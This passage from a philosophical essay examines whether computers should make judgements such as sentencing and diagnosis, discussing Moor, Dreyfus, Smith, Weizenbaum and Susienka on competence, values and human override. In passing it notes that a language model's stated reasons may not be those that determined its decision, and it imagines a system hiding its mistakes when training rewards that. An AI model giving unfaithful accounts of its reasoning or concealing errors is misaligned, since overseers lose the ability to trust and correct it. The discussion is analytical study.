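The remaining question is how well computers decide. Moor considered whether mathematics had already answered it, since there is a proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running. But this limit seems to apply to people too, so it gives them no advantage. He concluded that how well a computer performs any intellectual activity is a matter of fact that people can gather evidence about, and that for most activities nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people.

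Moor therefore rejected Simon and Newell's confidence as unproven. Computers in 1979 had nothing like the general intelligence of an average person, and he saw no strong evidence that they would soon acquire it. He was equally unpersuaded by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor used chemistry to show how uneven the evidence was. A program called DENDRAL could work out the structure of certain families of molecules as well as the best human experts, but in most of chemistry computers chose hypotheses no better than a novice did.

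The strongest argument for leaving every kind of judgement open to computers is that people's inability to explain how they make a judgement doesn't show that a program couldn't make it. An experienced judge or doctor often sees at once what matters in a case and cannot say how. Moor accepted this, but argued that something that looks capricious at one level may follow strict laws at another. The steps that people are unaware of may be steps that a computer could carry out. A computer might also reach equally good decisions by different steps, as the checkers program did. To rule out a kind of judgement in advance, someone would have to show that no computable process could produce good enough results.

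Moor added that people routinely judge one another competent by their performance, without inspecting anyone's brain. It would be odd to refuse the same kind of evidence from a machine. Chess supports his view, since the argument over whether a computer could beat the world champion ended when one did. So does the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding in the 1950s that simple formulas often predicted people's behaviour at least as well as clinicians did.

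Nobody has ruled out that a computer could make such judgements competently, but a court that wanted to use a program for sentencing would still need evidence about that particular program. Moor thought people were far too willing to accept "the computer says so" as a reason. He imagined a company announcing that its computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer had only identified the fifth of the workforce with the least seniority. The program may have been competent at sorting a list of dates, but the company's managers had decided on the layoff.

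### Records and reasons

The evidence needed to show competence depends on how easily people can tell a good decision from a bad one. Moor said that a decision falls under clear standards when people can mark it as correct or incorrect. Betting on a horse is an example, because the horse either wins or doesn't. The evidence of a bettor's competence is how regularly she picks winners in varied conditions, and it matters little how well she can explain her choices. The record also has to be long. Samuel's program had beaten a checkers champion, but Moor wanted to see many games against different opponents before calling it competent.

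Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to mark right or wrong. Choosing a career is like this for many people, and so is grading essays. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", but a colleague can read an essay, ask why it got a B and consider whether the reasons are good. For decisions like these, Moor gave most weight to the justifications. He placed MYCIN partly in this category because specialists disagree about the right treatment for some infections. He thought doctors could check the program by looking at the rules it displayed, even if they didn't know its overall record.

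A record is stronger evidence of competence than a justification, because the decision maker can't change the outcomes by being articulate. A justification is evidence of competence only if it at least partly reflects how the decision was made. MYCIN's explanations did, since the program printed the rules it had used. A language model's explanation may not, as the Anthropic experiments on hints and addition showed. A good argument for a B still supports giving this essay a B, but it is much weaker evidence that the next grade will be good, which is what a school needs to know before it hands over the marking.

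Moor also counted the program's internal workings as evidence, but he considered this evidence useful but inessential, because good enough performance would justify trust by itself. That seems right for predicting horse races but too relaxed for grading, where there is no clear record of performance and the program's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the grade. A school could partly make up for this by testing the program on many altered essays, changing the student's name or handwriting in one version and the quality of the argument in another, to see which changes affect the grade. This would still fit Moor's empirical approach, though it requires more than reading the justifications one at a time.

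### Three maxims and their counterexamples

Moor thought that even if a computer passed every test of competence, whether people should let it make the decision would still be a question of values. He examined three general rules that might answer this question, found each plausible, and rejected them all.

People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that competently decided which shoe someone should put on first would only make that person's life worse. This supports the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. But Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make a medical decision that doctors wanted to keep making, if it decided far better than they did and using it would save many lives and prevent much suffering.

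Another proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were factory work and long space voyages, which can be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make people do them. This argument is strongest when the people spared the work also bear the consequences of the mistakes. If a factory uses a less accurate program to spare its inspectors tedious work, its customers, not the inspectors, receive the extra faulty goods.

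Moor found one maxim the most reasonable, that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, but he still argued against it. He described a future in which computers drive cars and far fewer people die on the roads, but the accident rate soars whenever passengers take over. He argued that there would then be good moral and practical reasons to prevent passengers from taking over.

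The driving example defeats the maxim as stated, but the passenger lacks only one sort of control. A passenger who can't grab the wheel on a motorway may still belong to a public that can take the cars off the road if the accident figures turn out to be false. Moor's own position depends on this wider control. He held that computers can cause harm but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility for it, so people have a continuing duty to ask how competent a system is and why using it is better than relying on a person. Asking would be pointless if nobody could act on the answer. His counterexample therefore doesn't defeat a weaker maxim, that no computer should make decisions which nobody at all can reverse or stop.

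### The one prohibition

Moor concluded that people should treat computer decision making as an instrument and use it wherever it serves their goals better than the alternatives. This led him to a single exception, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. His examples of basic values were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding.

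The exception follows from the instrumental view. People judge whether a computer decides well by comparing the results with their goals. If the computer could change those goals, it could make any result count as a success. Moor's examples were a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of humans, and one that treated inconsistency as a mark of good reasoning. People would have no further standard for correcting such a computer, because basic values are by definition the ones they use to judge everything else.

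Moor thought this would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. A computer could in principle diagnose patients, sentence offenders and run much of the economy, as long as it served goals that people had set.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replied that nobody can keep values from computers in this way, because of the nature of values and how computer decision making involves them. The action threshold offers one way to understand the objection. Suppose an operation might prolong a patient's life but will certainly cause her weeks of pain. Let B be the benefit of operating if it works, after allowing for the pain, and C the harm if it doesn't, which is weeks of pain with no benefit. If B is nine times as large as C, a program should recommend the operation whenever the chance of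 success is above 10 per cent. If B and C are equal, the chance must be above 50 per cent. For a patient with a 30 per cent chance of success, the program should recommend the operation under the first weighting but not the second, and medical facts cannot settle which weighting is right.

Life and suffering are both on Moor's list of basic values, and the ratio of B to C expresses a priority between them. A program that recommends for or against the operation has to apply such a ratio, whether or not it is stated. So even an ordinary recommendation about one patient depends on the priorities that Moor wanted to reserve for people.

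Values also affect how competence is measured. Suppose two programs assess the same 1,000 loan applicants in a trial where the lender accepts everyone to see who repays. The two earlier banks both lose $4,000 on a default, but the first earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and the second earns $4,000.

| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaulters it would have accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Good borrowers it would have refused | 150 | 30 |
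| Cost of these mistakes to the first bank | $230,000 | $270,000 |
| Cost of these mistakes to the second bank | $680,000 | $360,000 |

Program A is better for the first bank and Program B for the second. The standards are clear, since every borrower either repays or defaults, but the record doesn't show which program is more competent until somebody decides how bad each kind of mistake is. Moor could accept this, because he always meant people to assess competence in light of their own goals. But it means that people can't measure competence from the facts alone and leave values for later.

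### Basic goals and everyday trade-offs

Moor's best defence is to distinguish between deciding a priority and applying one. If the patient tells her surgeon how much pain she would accept for a chance of a longer life, and the surgeon enters that ratio into the program, the program applies her priority without deciding it. The bank's ratio is an easier case, because profit is not a basic value and a manager can set the cut-off without consulting anyone's idea of a good life. On this reading, the prohibition covers basic goals and leaves everyday trade-offs to the machine.

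The defence works when someone has set the ratio, but often nobody has. A hospital might train a program on thousands of past decisions by its surgeons, some of them bold and others cautious, and the program would reproduce a blend that none of the surgeons would defend. It would be hard to say that the computer had decided how to weigh life against suffering, but no person would have decided it either. Moor's prohibition is meant for a computer that replaces people's priorities, and doesn't obviously cover one that supplies priorities where people never stated any.

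Such gaps are common because basic values are so general. Almost everyone agrees that long life is good and pain is bad, but that doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other when deciding on the operation. People work out the priority largely by deciding cases, so a program that decides ten thousand cases at the same threshold has in effect set a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly observes that, in technology generally, means and ends can be distinguished in analysis but are hard to separate in practice.

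Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, take the objection further than the threshold does. They deny that a program's code contains values. A value is something that people consider important, and people attribute values to a system because of what it does among them. In one of their examples, a social network showed a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering to fewer women than men. The code had no weight on gender, but the program was designed to keep costs down in an auction for advertising, and women were more expensive to reach because advertisers of consumer products bid heavily for young women's attention.

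On this account, inspecting the threshold is not enough, because a ratio that looks harmless can have unintended effects once other people respond to the system. Johnson and Verdicchio also stress that values change in meaning. They write that respect for persons had no particular connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to require doctors to obtain informed consent before experimenting on patients. Moor's claim that basic values stay fairly constant may be truer of the words than of what people take them to require. Moor (1985) later made a similar point, writing that computer technology gives people new possibilities for acting, so that new values emerge and people have to reconsider old ones.

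The objection weakens Moor's prohibition more than the rest of his view. He had said that people must find out the consequences of using a computer as well as its competence, and with the job advertisement, counting who saw it revealed a problem that reading the code would have missed. But he can't keep the idea that values are a short list which people settle once and then protect from the machine.

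A narrower prohibition would use his own distinction between ability and authority. A computer may calculate with priorities and even suggest them, but people should keep the authority to set them and to change them when they see the results. The surgeon can meet this condition by asking the patient and entering her ratio. A doctor who asks a language model whether to operate has more to do, because the model will answer even without information about how much pain the patient is willing to bear.

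## The view that judgement needs something programs lack

Moor thought that testing could show how well a computer judges. Other philosophers have argued that programs lack something that judgement depends on. Hubert Dreyfus thought this was an immediate grasp of what matters in a situation, and a program without it should sooner or later make mistakes that people can see. Brian Cantwell Smith thought it was a commitment to the world and to being right, which a program might lack even if it made no mistakes. Programs that learn from examples have considerably weakened Dreyfus's argument, but they hardly affect Smith's.

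### Why rules need more rules

Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) starts from how people notice what is relevant. In one example, a man betting on a horse race reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday. He knows the jockey takes such things hard, so he bets against the form. He does this without going through every fact about the jockey, but a program would have to work out whether each one mattered to the race, from the mother's death to a second cousin's election as dogcatcher.

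Dreyfus argued that adding a rule that bereaved jockeys ride badly wouldn't be enough, because a rule like this always needs another rule to determine when it applies. A standard example at the time was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, thought no imaginable program could work out that "pen" here means a playpen. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed giving programs enough everyday physics to work out that a toy box doesn't fit in a fountain pen. But if someone whispers the sentence in a spy film, the box may be tiny and the pen may well be a fountain pen. The program therefore needs a second rule for recognising spy films. To apply it, the program has to pick out the facts that identify the setting, perhaps what people are wearing but not how many insects are in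 the room, and which facts are relevant depends on some broader setting.

Sentencing has the same difficulty. Suppose a rule reduces the sentence of an offender who shows remorse. A second rule then has to define remorse, perhaps by whether the offender apologises. Some offenders apologise only because their lawyers told them to, so a third rule has to separate sincere apologies from the rest. A judge who has watched an offender for a week may see that he is sorry without using rules like these.

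Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts, since their needs and purposes shape what they notice. He took this idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. A computer has no purposes of its own, so its programmer has to start from features that mean the same thing in every context, and Dreyfus thought no such features existed. He concluded that nobody could write out skilled judgement as a set of rules.

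He accepted that brains obey the laws of physics and that a computer might in principle imitate one by solving equations for its chemistry. But such a program would be processing facts about chemicals, and its success wouldn't show that the bettor had been following rules about jockeys.

The regress shows that interpretation can't consist entirely of following rules, but not that only human needs can end the regress. Dreyfus himself considered the possibility that a machine might start with a few built-in reflexes, like a baby's response to smiles, and learn the rest. He wrote in 1972 that nobody in AI was working on this, and he doubted that fixed responses could explain how a child comes to understand situations flexibly.

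### From novice to expert

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave a fuller account of expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They claimed that people begin a skill by following rules and leave the rules behind as they improve. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrated the stages with a driver:

| Stage | What the driver does | How she decides |
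| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognise |
| Advanced beginner | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Also uses cues she has learned from examples |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and time on a bend, then decides whether to brake | Chooses what to concentrate on |
| Proficient | Feels that she is going too fast, then works out how much to slow down | Sees the problem at once but not the response |
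| Expert | Lifts her foot and brakes by the right amount | Sees both at once, without comparing options |

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) added a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated people. They also defended the brothers' claim that experts normally do what usually works, without solving problems or making decisions. Moor would have called the expert's braking a decision, since he didn't think deciding had to be conscious.

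A competent driver chooses what to concentrate on, so she feels at fault if the car skids. Stuart Dreyfus argued that people become experts only if they care about such successes and failures and let them sink in. He cited Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who stayed emotionally detached stopped improving and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules. Her findings fit his account, but an emotionally involved nurse probably also practises more and pays closer attention, so it is hard to tell how much the emotion itself contributes.

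The brothers also tested Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment involved only one player, but it suggests that strong players can find good moves with almost no conscious calculation. It cannot show whether their brains calculate unconsciously. Chess programs, which do calculate, now beat every grandmaster, so expert play doesn't require intuition.

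The account describes driving better than it does a difficult sentencing decision or diagnosis. Stuart Dreyfus accepted that experts in unfamiliar situations reason from facts and rules, much as beginners do. A puzzling patient is almost by definition unfamiliar, so her doctor may have to reason somewhat as MYCIN did. The doctor's intuition might matter most earlier, when something about the patient seems odd.

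### What Moor's reply leaves standing

Moor agreed that people usually take in a situation as a whole. His example was the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had." Readers get the pun without being aware of any analysis, and he admitted that computers in 1979 were "not good punsters". But he replied that these unconscious processes might still follow laws a computer could apply. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had been ruder about Dreyfus's earlier writings. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed.

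Dreyfus objected that people who appealed to unconscious rules had no evidence for them. That was fair, but he was the one claiming impossibility, and Moor was right that a description of how expertise feels can't establish that.

His reply doesn't refute a more practical claim, that people would never produce general good judgement by writing down rules. DENDRAL, the chemistry program he offered as a counterexample, doesn't refute it either, because chemists had already settled which facts mattered for the molecules it analysed. Refuting the claim would take a set of handwritten rules that coped with open-ended situations, including ones the people who wrote them had not foreseen. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus reported that attempts to write out common sense had blocked progress in the theory of AI for a decade. Researchers kept trying and produced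 useful programs for narrow subjects, but nothing that would refute Dreyfus.

### Systems that learn from examples

By 1988 many researchers were turning to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units until their outputs match a set of examples. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the case against rules did not apply to these networks, because a network can learn a skill without anybody first working out a theory of it.

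Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised a different objection. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, but the examples don't settle what counts as the same type. The series 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, because each number is double the last, or with 14, because the gaps between the numbers are 2, then 4, then 6. Most people share a sense of which answer is more natural. A designer can build a preference into the network, but this supplies only the designer's good sense, and only for the kinds of case he had in mind. They suggested that a machine might need human desires and emotions, and a body that can get hurt, to generalise as people do.

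Language models are strong evidence against that suggestion. They have no human body, yet they can explain the Columbus pun and tell whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen in stories that nobody prepared them for. They probably learn much of the human sense of what is natural from human writing, which gives them some of the benefit of having a body.

Most of them find relevant context through a calculation called attention. As the model processes each word, it gives the earlier words scores for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If word i has the score s_i, its weight is:

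w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Suppose that when the model reaches "pen" in the story about the toy box, "toy" scores 2, "John" scores 1 and "was" scores 0. If we ignore the other words, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "toy" has the most influence on how the model represents "pen". Training set the numbers that produce these scores, and nobody wrote a rule that toys matter to the meaning of "pen". A real model repeats the calculation many times with different sets of scores.

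Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that attention seems to solve the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but argues that the model calculates relevance without caring about anything. A program can give one interpretation a 60 per cent chance of being right and another 40 per cent, but on this view it cannot recognise that some situations call for a commitment instead of a probability. Shakeri also objects that attention puts everything on one scale, which leaves no room for things that cannot be compared. This objection seems to confuse the weights on words with the values the words describe, since a model that uses such weights can still write that no sum of money makes up for a lost friendship. But Shakeri presents this reading as an interpretation of the mathematics and doesn't claim that the mathematics proves it.

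Some of Shakeri's claims are about what AI systems can do. One is that they can't recognise when optimising is the wrong approach. People could test this by asking a model to add up points to decide which of two friends to drop, and seeing whether it questions the method.

It is harder to test whether learned systems notice what matters without someone picking it out for them. The frame problem began as a puzzle about how a program can keep track of everything an action leaves unchanged without checking every fact, and philosophers widened it into a question about how anyone knows what to ignore. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests language models on a version of this problem using written questions. But whoever writes such a question has already chosen which facts to include, just as someone had already examined the patients in the MYCIN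 study.

A better test would be to put an agent to work for months in an office or on a hospital ward and record what it failed to notice. If it missed important things no more often than experienced staff did, Dreyfus's case would look very weak. If it kept making mistakes that experienced people almost never make, and more training did not remove them, his case would look much stronger.

### Reckoning and judgement

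Smith's argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) doesn't predict mistakes of this kind. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a lecture summary, he defined reckoning as the calculating kind of rationality that computers excel at, and judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. This is much narrower than reaching a conclusion that no agreed procedure settles, which a program could do very well while still only reckoning in Smith's terms.

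The commitment he had in mind is to the world itself rather than to a description of it. Suppose a bank's file says that an applicant missed a payment, and the applicant denies it. A reckoning system calculates a risk from the entry. A loan officer with judgement understands that the entry is about something that either happened or didn't, and she cares which, because a mistake would be unfair to the applicant. She is dispassionate in that she sets her own interests aside, but she still wants to get it right. The philosopher John Haugeland similarly remarked, and Stuart Dreyfus repeated, that chess programs are good at winning but "do not give a damn" about it.

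Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, argues that more computing power would not supply this commitment, because the barrier is how algorithms engage with the world. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a colleague's recollection, quotes Smith denying that deep learning or any proposed successor would lead to genuine intelligence. He also expected AI to be about as important as the Scientific Revolution, so impressive results alone would not have changed his mind.

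Whether anything could have counted against Smith's view depends on what caring involves. If caring affects behaviour, people can look for the effects. A system that cared about being right would check a doubtful record without being told to, and would report its own mistakes even when its training rewarded it for hiding them. A system that did this reliably in new situations would be evidence against Smith. But he might reply that a system could behave this way and still not care. Then no behaviour could count against his view, and the evidence would have to come from the system's internal workings, where there is no agreed test for caring.

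On that second reading, the argument gives no reason to expect worse sentences or diagnoses from a machine. It also sets a standard that people often fail to meet. Robodebt's averaging program had no concern for what anyone had really earned, but the officials who kept it running for four years were capable of that concern and did not act on it. Smith worried that people would give machines tasks that need judgement, but he offered no clear way to identify those tasks. Deciding whether to waive a parking fine might need judgement or only reckoning.

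### Practical wisdom and language models

Recent arguments about whether language models could have good judgement often use Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act on it. In a 2016 conference abstract, the philosopher Shannon Vallor listed the capacities it combines, including moral perception, fitting emotions, imagination and deliberation. She thought artificial agents had none of them, and the closest thing she found was the narrow strategic skill of the Go program AlphaGo. Language models have since made part of her list harder to apply, because they can write moral deliberation that is often sensible, whatever process produces it.

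Groff and Symons's argument against AI in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* (2023) also covers models that learn from examples. They hold that practical wisdom is neither following rules nor generalising from examples. A model that had learned perfectly from the decisions of a thousand wise judges would still only be generalising, so it would not be wise. Groff and Symons take this to be true by definition, so no observation could refute it. But a defendant would have less reason to care about the definition if a model decided as well as a wise judge even in cases unlike any it had learned from.

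*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similarly demanding standard from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. It argues that chatbots adapt to what users write but do not reflect on their own norms and change their behaviour as a result. This claim can be partly tested by checking whether an argument about fairness changes a model's decisions in later cases or only its next reply.

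Other researchers think designers might be able to build at least some of what programs lack. In an abstract in the University of Gdańsk's conference programme *Phronesis in Theory & Practice* (2025), the philosopher Mario De Caro connects AI's move from following rules to learning with proposals that it could acquire virtuous behaviour.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, argues that predicting text and learning from people's preferences do not produce wisdom by themselves. A model trained this way may, for example, repeat opinions just because they are common. An agent without lasting memory can't learn from earlier failures, so the proposal calls for memory, records of what went wrong, and regret. It also calls for systems to check whether an action will affect anyone besides the user and whether it can be undone.

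Engineers can build most of these things, although regret is a harder case. *Architectural Wisdom* lists regret, along with memory and records of failure, as something a system needs to learn why its earlier reasoning went wrong. Stuart Dreyfus's expert nurse learns from her mistakes because they upset her. An agent could keep a record of its mistakes and act differently next time without being upset. If such agents kept improving in unfamiliar cases until they matched experienced nurses, that would be good evidence that expertise requires learning from mistakes but not feeling bad about them.

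## The view that some judgements should stay with people even if machines make them well

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or therapist, even if the computers could do them. He came to this view partly because of how people had responded to a program he had written.

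### ELIZA and its patients

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, after helping to build a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of the program's history, quotes Weizenbaum as saying he chose a therapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations where one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

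ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the one its script ranked highest, and built a reply from the surrounding words. In a conversation reprinted in Lapham's Quarterly's *Talking Cure*, a client types that her boyfriend made her come here, and the program swaps the pronouns to produce "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentions her mother, it replies with a question about her family. The script ranked "everybody" above "I" because Weizenbaum thought people who say "everybody" usually mean someone in particular, so the reply could be a question about who that was. According to 99% Invisible, the program used stock phrases such as "please go on" when it found no keyword.

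People still confided in ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture from the University of St Andrews, lists this wish for privacy among the reactions that shocked him, along with the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

Therapists' reactions also shocked Weizenbaum. In a passage of the book quoted in the blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021), he recalled that some practising psychiatrists seriously believed DOCTOR could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues had suggested in 1966 that a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour, which would help hospitals short of therapists. Weizenbaum had taken it for granted that a therapist had to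 recognise an emotional problem from the inside to help someone with it.

### What Weizenbaum claimed

Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes even get them right, but that "they ought not be given such tasks". His reason was that computers would always reach these decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum also separated deciding from choosing. A program can decide, meaning it can calculate what to do once it has a goal, but he reserved choosing for people, who settle what matters and take responsibility for it. For example, a program might calculate the shortest sentence that would keep an offender's risk of committing another crime below 10 per cent. Someone would still have to choose to base the sentence on that risk rather than on what the offender deserves. Weizenbaum took part of this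 idea from Hannah Arendt, who had written that the officials behind American policy in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated".

Readers have often taken Weizenbaum to mean that computers could never be intelligent enough for such work. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed the book in 1976 and listed as its first main point that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted page 210 of the book, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. He had also written that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers can't do something.

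Weizenbaum claimed that a computer would learn about the world differently from someone who grew up among people, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg found this the most persuasive part of the book, and wrote in *Weizenbaum book* (1976) that compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human, including having shared love. McCarthy was less impressed, and pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. This shows that people can reach a similar understanding with much less sensory information, but people who are deaf and blind also have human needs and usually families who care for them, so the example is weak evidence about computers.

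Benjamin Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, accepted that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from an intelligent computer. But he thought this made computers unsuitable as judges or psychiatrists for technical reasons, not moral ones. Engineers might fix a technical problem, and if a lack of shared culture is the only objection, a computer that acquired the culture would be fit for the job.

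Moor made a similar reply in 1979. He thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at choosing treatments for one. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by the "bases" of a decision. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, he had not shown why they must be unacceptable. If he meant the reasons it could give, a computer might conceivably offer detailed precedents, or even a superb theory of justice.

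This answers Weizenbaum only where his argument is about ability. Moor allowed that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to make some decisions. It is hard to tell from Weizenbaum's book how much his case depends on ability. In a draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) found the book sweeping and contradictory when he reread it decades later.

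### Therapy that works

McCarthy asked what could be wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but it harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He thought many surgeons spend so long seeing patients as objects to cut and sew that they come to see everyone this way, including themselves. A surgeon needs some distance while cutting, but nobody should lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum feared that therapy from a computer would necessarily lead patients to see themselves this way.

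Two days later, McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, said that a lobotomy doesn't cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. By this definition, a therapy that similarly damaged people's view of themselves would not be a cure either. McCarthy had no program to defend, and he thought work on a computer therapist was premature until researchers understood the mind better. But he asked whether it would be immoral even to try to make one if its makers tested it for benefits and side effects, as medicine normally requires, and he challenged Weizenbaum to debate this at MIT. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) told a colleague that his answer still stood, since McCarthy seemed unwilling to modify his review, or "correct" it, as Weizenbaum would have put it.

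McCarthy was right that much of this is a question about side effects. Weizenbaum predicted that patients would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could ask patients about this after treatment, but trials of machine therapy have mostly measured symptoms. Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA hardly supports his prediction, because the users he described made a different mistake, which was to treat the machine as a person.

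Weizenbaum also feared that machine therapy would change what a culture thinks it means to be human. An ordinary trial could not detect this change, because the treated and untreated patients would live in the same culture. McCarthy's tests would therefore not have settled the whole disagreement. But Weizenbaum supported his fear about culture mainly with the comparison to surgeons.

Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to build MYCIN, tried to reduce the book to an argument that people could check. In Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), it runs as follows:

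1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any experience that language can't describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan offered voting as a counterexample to the opening premise, since it is better to treat voters as anonymous. A clerk who counts ballots should know nothing about the voters' hopes or troubles. The premise therefore needs an explanation of when people deserve attention as individuals, and Buchanan thought the book left readers to work out most of this themselves.

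He also objected to Weizenbaum's suggestion that scientists who refuse to do dangerous research need not explain why. If scientists give no reasons, the public and its representatives can't make informed decisions about the research. Likewise, people who think computers should not sentence defendants owe an explanation to the defendants who might have preferred to be sentenced by a computer.

### A sentencing program

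People who want to keep human judges usually give some mix of three reasons: a defendant deserves recognition from another person, somebody must be answerable for the sentence, and sentencing loses its point when no person does it. Each reason requires something different from a court, which is easier to see when a program can sentence well.

Suppose a court has two judges, and for the same second burglary offence one gives 12 months in prison and the other gives 24. Defendants are equally likely to get either judge. The court tries a program that gives 18 months in every case with the same relevant facts and prints its reasons. A program that gave every burglar ten years would also be consistent, so suppose that experienced lawyers find the sentences fair and the reasons as good as a judge's. Suppose too that the printed reasons are the ones that determined the sentence, which is often not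 true of the reasons a language model gives. No program is known to meet all these conditions, but if one did, the only objections left would be those that have nothing to do with competence.

### Being judged by a person

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a recent version of the argument from recognition. She starts from what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve because they are human moral agents, whatever they have done. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires another person to bear its moral weight, by which she means appreciating what the decision means for that particular individual, endorsing it and taking responsibility for it.

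Susienka argues that an AI system can propose an 18-month sentence but cannot take responsibility for applying it to a particular person, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A clerk who reads out the result doesn't take responsibility for it either. The argument is strongest for judges and doctors because they already have duties to particular people, and it applies even when the machine's answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by H. S. Thompson that nobody should let a computer judge people unless it could recognise that it shared in their humanity, since otherwise it would lack compassion.

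Susienka adds that a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him in a few respects. This part of her argument is less convincing. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a 30 per cent risk of default is useful information about a loan applicant even though it is calculated from other people's loans. Judges also rely on what they have learned from earlier offenders. The program in the example considers the facts of this burglary, so it could take more account of the man's circumstances than a hurried judge would.

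Human judges don't always provide recognition. A judge with thirty cases to hear before lunch may hardly look at the defendant. Susienka can reply that this judge is failing in a duty, whereas using a program leaves no one who could fulfil it. The reply is fair, but a defendant who gets the hurried judge receives no more recognition than he would from the program. The argument therefore gives courts a reason to allow judges more time as well as to keep them.

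The best reply to Susienka is that the defendant himself might prefer the program. If he doesn't know which judge he will get, he can expect 18 months on average from the judges and exactly 18 from the program, so the program protects him from getting the stricter judge. He might reasonably care more about this than about having a person look him in the eye, especially if judges have treated people like him unfairly. Susienka accepts that some people may prefer an AI judge for this reason, and she doesn't want to stop them.

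That concession limits the argument. If the defendant deserves recognition but can give it up, the court should offer him a human judge but need not require him to have one. It would have to ask him to choose before it assigned a judge. Otherwise defendants who got the lenient judge would keep her and the rest would choose the program, so some burglars would serve 12 months and others 18 for the same crime. Victims might also object to a sentence that depended on the burglar's preference.

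### Someone to answer for the sentence

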